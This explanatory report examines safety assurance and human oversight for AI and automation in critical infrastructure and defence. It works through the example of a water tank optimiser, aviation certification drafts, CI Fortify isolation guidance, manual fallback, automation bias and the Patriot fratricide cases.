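A learned model has far too many possible inputs to test them all. The runway network in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* is tiny by modern standards and takes an image of only 128 pixels, but with 256 shades of grey per pixel there are about 10^308 possible images. Mathematical tools can prove some properties of such networks without trying every image, and the network's developers simplified its images so that they could use one. Large models are much harder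 to analyse. It is also hard to state what should be proved, because nobody can write down exactly which images show a runway. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend concentrating proofs on the components and interfaces for which engineers can specify correct behaviour.

Proofs depend on assumptions about the real world. The Simplex proof by Slagel and colleagues, for example, assumes frequent enough checks and a trusted fallback, and leaves aside the difficulties of deploying the design in industry. A proof for the tank would assume that:

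- the sensor is accurate to 0.05 m;
- the valve closes within 60 seconds;
- the net inflow never exceeds 0.5 cubic metres a second;
- the computer runs the monitor on time;
- nobody has changed the takeover level.

Technicians can check most of these assumptions in an afternoon, which is far more practical than 30 million hours of testing. But the assumptions can stop being true without anyone noticing, so the plant has to keep checking them. The sensor frozen at 4.59 m violates the first assumption, and a correct proof would not protect against that.

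### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that leads from the evidence to a claim about safety. Assessors can then question each step, instead of receiving a pile of test reports. For the tank, the top of the case might look like this:

```
CLAIM: the tank overflows at most once in 10,000 years
  |
  +-- At most 0.1 dangerous requests a year reach the protection
  |      Evidence: controller failure records, fault-injection tests
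  |
  +-- The protection fails at most once per 1,000 requests
  |      Evidence: proof of the monitor, timed valve closures,
  |                3,000 hardware tests
  |
  +-- No single cause produces both failures
         Evidence: separate sensors and power, review of shared parts
```

The figures from the first two branches multiply to give the target of 0.0001 overflows a year, but only if the third branch holds. The third branch has the weakest evidence because it rests on a review instead of a measurement, so an assessor with limited time should check it first.

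The main criticism of assurance cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, one of the two researchers behind the N-version experiment, argued in 2011 that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will find reasons to think so. She would rather have them look for ways it could be unsafe. The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006, which killed 14 people, supports her concern. The aircraft had a safety case, but an independent review found in 2009 that the people involved in preparing it had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway".

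Supporters of assurance cases reply that the method can include a search for faults. Bloomfield and Rushby's version, Assurance 2.0, requires engineers to look for "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false, and to record how they dealt with each one. The frozen sensor is a defeater for the tank's second branch. Independent reviewers can also argue in a counter-case that the system is unsafe. Supporters add that checklists and standards don't prevent bias either, and that an explicit argument at least lets outsiders see the weak steps.

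These replies are reasonable, but they work only if the reviewers have the time, access and independence to reject the case. A company under pressure to deliver can fill in a list of defeaters mechanically. Assessors should therefore ask what the search for defeaters changed in the design, and examine the case more closely if it changed nothing.

### What aviation authorities ask for

Aviation has the most detailed plans for certifying AI, but most of them are unfinished:

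| Document | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposed specifications and concept paper | Proposal published in 2025, latest concept paper still a draft in 2026 | Intended use, safety assessment, control of data and training, human factors, risk mitigation |
| ARP6983/ED-324, from SAE and EUROCAE | Still in development in June 2026 | Hazard assessment, requirements for performance and data quality, records of the learning process |
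| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024, advisory | Compliance with existing safety rules, experience from less critical uses |
| Overarching properties | Research sponsored by the FAA | Arguments for intent, correctness and innocuity |

Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA's proposal allows for "controlled experimentation" in lower-risk areas. The draft concept paper, which was open for comment until 12 August 2026, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules.

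The joint standard has taken longer than planned. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, once gave a target of December 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) moved the target to June 2026, after a first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The draft allows errors within set thresholds and requires more evidence where a failure could cause more harm.

The standard also leaves out information security and human factors. A later version of EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists separate reports on both, due by the end of 2026, and one on reinforcement learning, due in mid-2027. Until then, a manufacturer could meet every objective in the standard without showing how its model behaves under attack. That is a serious gap for defence, where test results from normal conditions are weak evidence of how a model will perform in a contested mission.

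The research on overarching properties is more ambitious because it addresses DAL A, which the draft standard excludes. A product has to possess three properties:

- **Intent:** the written requirements correctly and completely describe what the users want.
- **Correctness:** the product meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect.

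The researchers applied these to a hypothetical aircraft that uses three cameras, each with its own network, to stay on the runway centreline after landing. For intent, engineers must show that the training data match the intended conditions. For correctness, they must test the finished network on data that the development team has not used. They also need to break down the results by condition, because the example network's average squared error was at least four times higher at night than in the morning, in the afternoon or under cloud.

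Innocuity is the hardest to show, because engineers usually can't trace parts of a network to particular requirements. The researchers instead want engineers to identify every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, and to address each one through requirements on the network or on the equipment that uses its output. They admit it is hard to prove that the list is complete.

As a safeguard, the flight management system must announce a failure when all three position estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. If glare or darkness leads all three networks to the same wrong answer, their estimates will agree and this check will not detect the error. An independent position source, such as the GPS monitor Collins Aerospace used in its taxiing experiments, could detect it without anyone having to list every way a network can fail.

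## Running when the AI or the network is lost

If the tank's optimiser crashes or its link fails, the controller waits up to 65 minutes for a valid message and then returns the level to 2.5 m. If the supplier reports that the model was trained on falsified data, no automatic fallback starts, because the model's messages still pass every check. Staff then have to take the optimiser out of service themselves and run the tank without it, perhaps for months.

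### From detection to return

1. Staff detect the problem through an alarm, an odd run of targets or a warning from the supplier.
2. An operator removes the optimiser's authority with a switch on the controller, which then ignores all outside targets. The switch has to work without the network.
3. Staff disconnect the optimiser.
4. The conventional controller holds the level at 2.5 m. If it is suspect too, staff work the valve by hand.
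5. Staff copy the logs, the model file and the exchanged messages to storage that an intruder cannot reach.
6. Engineers restore the system from a version they know to be good.
7. The optimiser regains authority in stages, as a new model would.

If staff unplugged the optimiser first, the controller would keep the last target for up to 65 minutes, and that target could be 3.9 m with a storm coming. The order changes if an intruder is already inside the control network, because the connection is then the more urgent danger. Staff should also copy the records before anyone restarts a machine, since a restart erases anything held only in memory.

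Finding an uncompromised backup can be difficult. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports on a survey of 330 professionals conducted by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company. About 17 per cent of the incidents they described had gone undetected for more than a month. In those cases, a plant that kept only 30 days of backups would have none from before the intrusion.

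### The CI Fortify guidance

In October 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* set two goals for operators of critical infrastructure: to be able to isolate their vital systems from all other networks for three months while maintaining critical services, and to be able to rebuild those systems completely and quickly. The rebuild relies on tested offline backups of firmware, settings and procedures.

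CISA adopted the idea in May 2026 with a looser target of "weeks to months". According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA tells operators to assume that in a conflict, outside connections will be unreliable and attackers will already have some access to the control network. Isolation does not remove an attacker who is already inside, so operators also need to be able to rebuild.

A more detailed joint guide followed in July 2026, as Plumb (2026) reports in *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks*. This guide, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify — Advice for isolating vital systems*, speaks only of an "extended period", so the three-month figure still comes from the 2025 document. Its six steps could look like this for a tank that feeds a cooling circuit:

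| Step | At the tank |
|---|---|
| Identify vital systems | The controller, sensors, valves, pumps and overflow protection, but not the optimiser |
| Identify critical customers and set a service target | The cooling circuit needs 0.2 m³/s and a level of at least 1.0 m |
| Group networks by criticality and trust | The zones the designers have already drawn |
| Map every connection | The set-point gateway, outgoing readings, supplier access, and any office login or time server |
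| Build separation and isolation points | Network equipment used only for control, and a link that staff can unplug |
| Create and test an isolation plan | Agreed triggers, named staff and a printed copy |

Separation means that vital systems share no active network or computing equipment with other systems. Isolation means being able to disconnect vital systems from the others and keep them working. Without separation, an operator who disconnects the office network may lose the control room's screens because they run on a server in the office data centre.

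The guide recommends isolating in stages. In its example, an electricity company first blocks remote workers, then remote access from its own premises, then all links to office systems, then less important links to other control networks, and finally everything else. The agencies advise practising isolating all vital systems, because testing only some can miss dependencies.

Isolation creates risks because systems miss security updates, outside specialists can see less of them, and staff carry data in on USB sticks. The machines that scan those sticks may no longer have the updates to check them properly. The agencies also accept that complete isolation may be impractical for operators with scattered sites or services that depend on the internet. Those operators instead need stronger boundaries and the ability to rebuild quickly.

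Many plants are far from fully isolating their operational technology (OT) networks. According to an analysis by Forescout, a company that sells network security products, only 13% of OT network segments are fully isolated (Kovacs, 2026).

### Why a vital service cannot depend on a cloud model

A cloud-hosted model is outside the isolation point, so a plant loses access to it when it disconnects. ComplexDiscovery's *CISA’s CI Fortify rewrites the disconnection playbook for critical infrastructure* lists cloud platforms among the things utilities should be ready to do without for weeks or months. The tank can still use a cloud optimiser, because its controller works without one. A plant that needs a cloud model to balance its process cannot meet the target, however reliable the model is.

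Moving the model on site solves the problem only if it can also start and run offline. The law firm Crowell, in *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, advises operators to look for recovery procedures that need a licensing server or the business network. Without an outside link, the tank's optimiser would also stop receiving electricity prices. The simplest test is to disconnect that link, restart everything and see what fails to start.

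Conventional software creates the same dependence. In September 2025, a cyberattack on check-in software from Collins Aerospace disrupted several European airports, and some went back to handwritten boarding passes. Waterfall Security's *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026) cites the case as a reason to have rapid recovery or manual fallbacks for critical systems that third parties run.

### Running the tank by hand

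Losing only the optimiser costs little. Suppose the electricity bill would be $100,000 a year without any optimisation. The optimiser saves 11 per cent, so three months without it would cost an extra $2,750. A fixed pumping timetable stored in the controller would still save 9 per cent, reducing the extra cost to $500. Staff would need to check the level once a shift and change the timetable if the tariff changed.

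Losing the controller as well is much harder. Suppose an operator can match the inflow to the outflow to within 0.02 cubic metres a second. The level can then drift by

0.02 m³/s ÷ 100 m² × 3,600 s = 0.72 m

in an hour. Starting from 2.5 m, it could fall to 1.5 m in about 83 minutes, so someone has to adjust the valve every hour. That means 2,160 visits in 90 days, and a team of about five people to cover every shift.

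Operators need to know how to release the valve from automatic control, how far to turn it, how to read the gauge on the tank itself, and whom to call when demand downstream changes. Even a perfect operator can't prevent every overflow with hourly visits. If the outflow stopped just after a visit and the net inflow rose to 0.5 cubic metres a second, the tank would overflow in a little over eight minutes. The visits therefore replace only the controller, and the float switch and its separate valve must stay in service to protect against overflow.

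### Can people take over?

In a survey published in November 2026, SANS asked 696 industrial security professionals whether their critical operations could run safely in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Fifteen per cent said they were fully capable of this and 34 per cent partially, while 40 per cent did not know (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*).

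In a separate SANS survey, every security executive who answered expected production to continue if an attacker fully compromised the office network. The contrast is less direct than it looks. Hinton (2026) points out in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that the two groups answered different questions and that SANS did not disclose how many executives took part. Seven security vendors sponsored the survey.

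The 15 per cent is also not an estimate of how many plants could meet the CI Fortify target, because the survey asked about running without central control, and an isolated plant can keep its local controllers. But 48 hours is a short test compared with many ransomware outages. Hinton reports that 31 per cent of ransomware incidents put a facility or system out of action for eight to 30 days, and another 11 per cent for one to three months.

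In 2023, the SANS Institute found that a higher share of organisations, 56 per cent, had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during an incident. The two figures do not show a decline, because the 2023 question also covered reduced operation and set no minimum duration.

Manual operation can work, as it did after the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity distributors. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them.

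#### Takeover time, over-reliance and skill loss

Much of the experimental evidence on takeover comes from driving. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 people took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over from an automated car when they were under no time pressure. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A person can therefore take over well before they are controlling the system properly. A plant operator usually has more time than a driver, but may first have to work out what has gone wrong.

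People also stop looking for problems that a machine is supposed to report. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored a simulated flight, some with an automated aid. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it missed the event 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. The participants were not trained operators, but the result is a reason not to measure human oversight by whether a person was present.

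Some skills fade faster than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display and recognising instrument failures. Operators at the tank would probably forget how the level responds to a change in demand before they forgot how to turn the valve.

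Learned models may have a similar effect. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

### How much time each kind of oversight leaves

| Arrangement | Time for a person at the tank | If nobody responds |
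|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Up to 30 minutes, until the next target is due | The old target stays |
| Supervision with a veto | The waiting period, say 5 minutes | The new target takes effect |
| Intervention after an alarm | About 85 seconds at the maximum rate of rise | The tank overflows unless automatic protection acts |

The last figure assumes an alarm at 4.2 m. Because the valve takes 60 seconds to operate and the sensor may read 0.05 m too low, the operator must give the command before the reading reaches 4.65 m. The level takes 90 seconds to rise that far, and the alarm may come 5 seconds late.

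Process-safety engineers often allow an operator at least ten minutes to respond to an alarm. The level in this tank can rise by 3 m in that time, so the alarm would have to sound at about 1.6 m. That is near the bottom of the optimiser's normal range, so the alarm would sound almost constantly. Only automatic protection can therefore guard the tank against its fastest possible rise.

Approval gives the operator the most time and is the safest arrangement if they fail to respond, but someone who has to approve 17,520 targets a year may stop reading them. A veto takes less work, but targets then take effect even when the operator is absent. For the tank, it makes sense to let ordinary targets through automatically and require approval for unusual ones, such as a rise above 3.5 m when rain is forecast.

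### Drills that test the fallback

Jason Christopher, who wrote the SANS reports, argues that "an untested assumption is not a capability." According to Zorz, executives require office security staff to attend 83 per cent of incident exercises, but require plant managers and frontline operators to attend only 58 per cent. In the 2025 survey, Christopher found that only about a third of organisations tested or simulated recovery of their control systems.

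The tank's owner could run these drills:

| Drill | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Switch the optimiser off without warning | Time until the operator notices and confirms that the level is returning to 2.5 m |
| Disconnect every outside link for a week | Functions that stop, and connections nobody had recorded |
| Run by hand for 72 hours, across all shifts | Highest and lowest levels, late visits, staff hours |
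| Repeat without the two most experienced people | The same, and how often staff had to ask for help |
| Rebuild the controller on spare hardware from the offline backup | Hours until it passes its tests |

The drill without the experienced staff may reveal the most. Hinton reports that 68 per cent of respondents said losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk. The float switch should stay active during drills so that a mistake does not flood the site.

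One successful run without the optimiser is weak evidence that staff can manage without it, especially if the best crew was on duty. Staff could practise regularly by switching it off for one day a month, which would cost about $360 a year in lost savings and would also take staff time.

Measured recovery times are also more useful than estimates. In the 2026 survey, 27 per cent of respondents believed they could restore their most critical facility within a day. Among organisations that test their plans every year and fully include control systems in continuity planning, 46 per cent believed this. Testing may have made them faster, or better-run organisations may test more. Hinton adds that Cohesity, a data-protection company, found real recoveries take about twice as long as planned.

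### When stopping is a failure

An air-defence battery that stops working during a missile attack leaves the people it protects exposed. The US Army's Patriot system therefore has a largely automatic mode, and its use in Iraq in 2003 shows that a human in the loop may add little.

On 23 March, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado and killed both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the Tornado's identification signal was not working. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on recognising false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked the wider airspace picture that might have corrected the mistake. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited,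 the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Two days later, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it, without injuring anyone. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* describes how the crew saw a false ballistic-missile track and ordered the launchers to "ready". They did not intend to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched.

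These systems used conventional automation rather than machine learning. A US Defense Science Board task force noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties among about 60 Patriot units, so even a very rare error was likely to occur. It recommended more operator oversight. But a crew that hesitates over a real anti-radiation missile may lose its radar and be killed.

One compromise is to let the system fire by itself only at ballistic missiles, which leave very little time to respond, and have people decide about everything else using data from other radars. This might have saved the Tornado, but not the F/A-18, because in that case the false track was of a ballistic missile. To prevent that, the system would need a second radar to confirm the track before firing.

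Uncrewed aircraft face a related problem when an enemy jams their radio link. Sofia and colleagues point out that the aircraft's software can adjust the acceptable level of risk, as well as keep working with reduced functions. An aircraft escorting a crewed fighter could leave the pilot undefended if it flies home, or attack a target that is no longer valid if it carries on.

Designers can decide before the mission which functions continue after contact is lost. For example, an aircraft could continue to fly, avoid collisions, evade missiles and share what it sees whenever the link allows, while its permission to fire expires two minutes after the last contact. A shorter limit would let an enemy disarm the aircraft with a brief burst of jamming. With a longer one, the situation may change too much before the permission expires, since an aircraft flying at 250 m/s covers 30 km in two minutes.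 Under a 2012 US Defense Department directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that lost contact could not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen.

The command-support tool needs a fallback too, because a headquarters must keep making decisions when its language model is unavailable. Staff can keep a plain list of unit positions and a paper map, update both every half hour, and spend part of each exercise working from them alone. Sofia and colleagues place the validation of software-defined defence systems with real operators, under realistic conditions, in 2029 and 2030. Until then, commanders will have to use their own exercises to find out how much slower their staff work without the model and which reports the staff miss.
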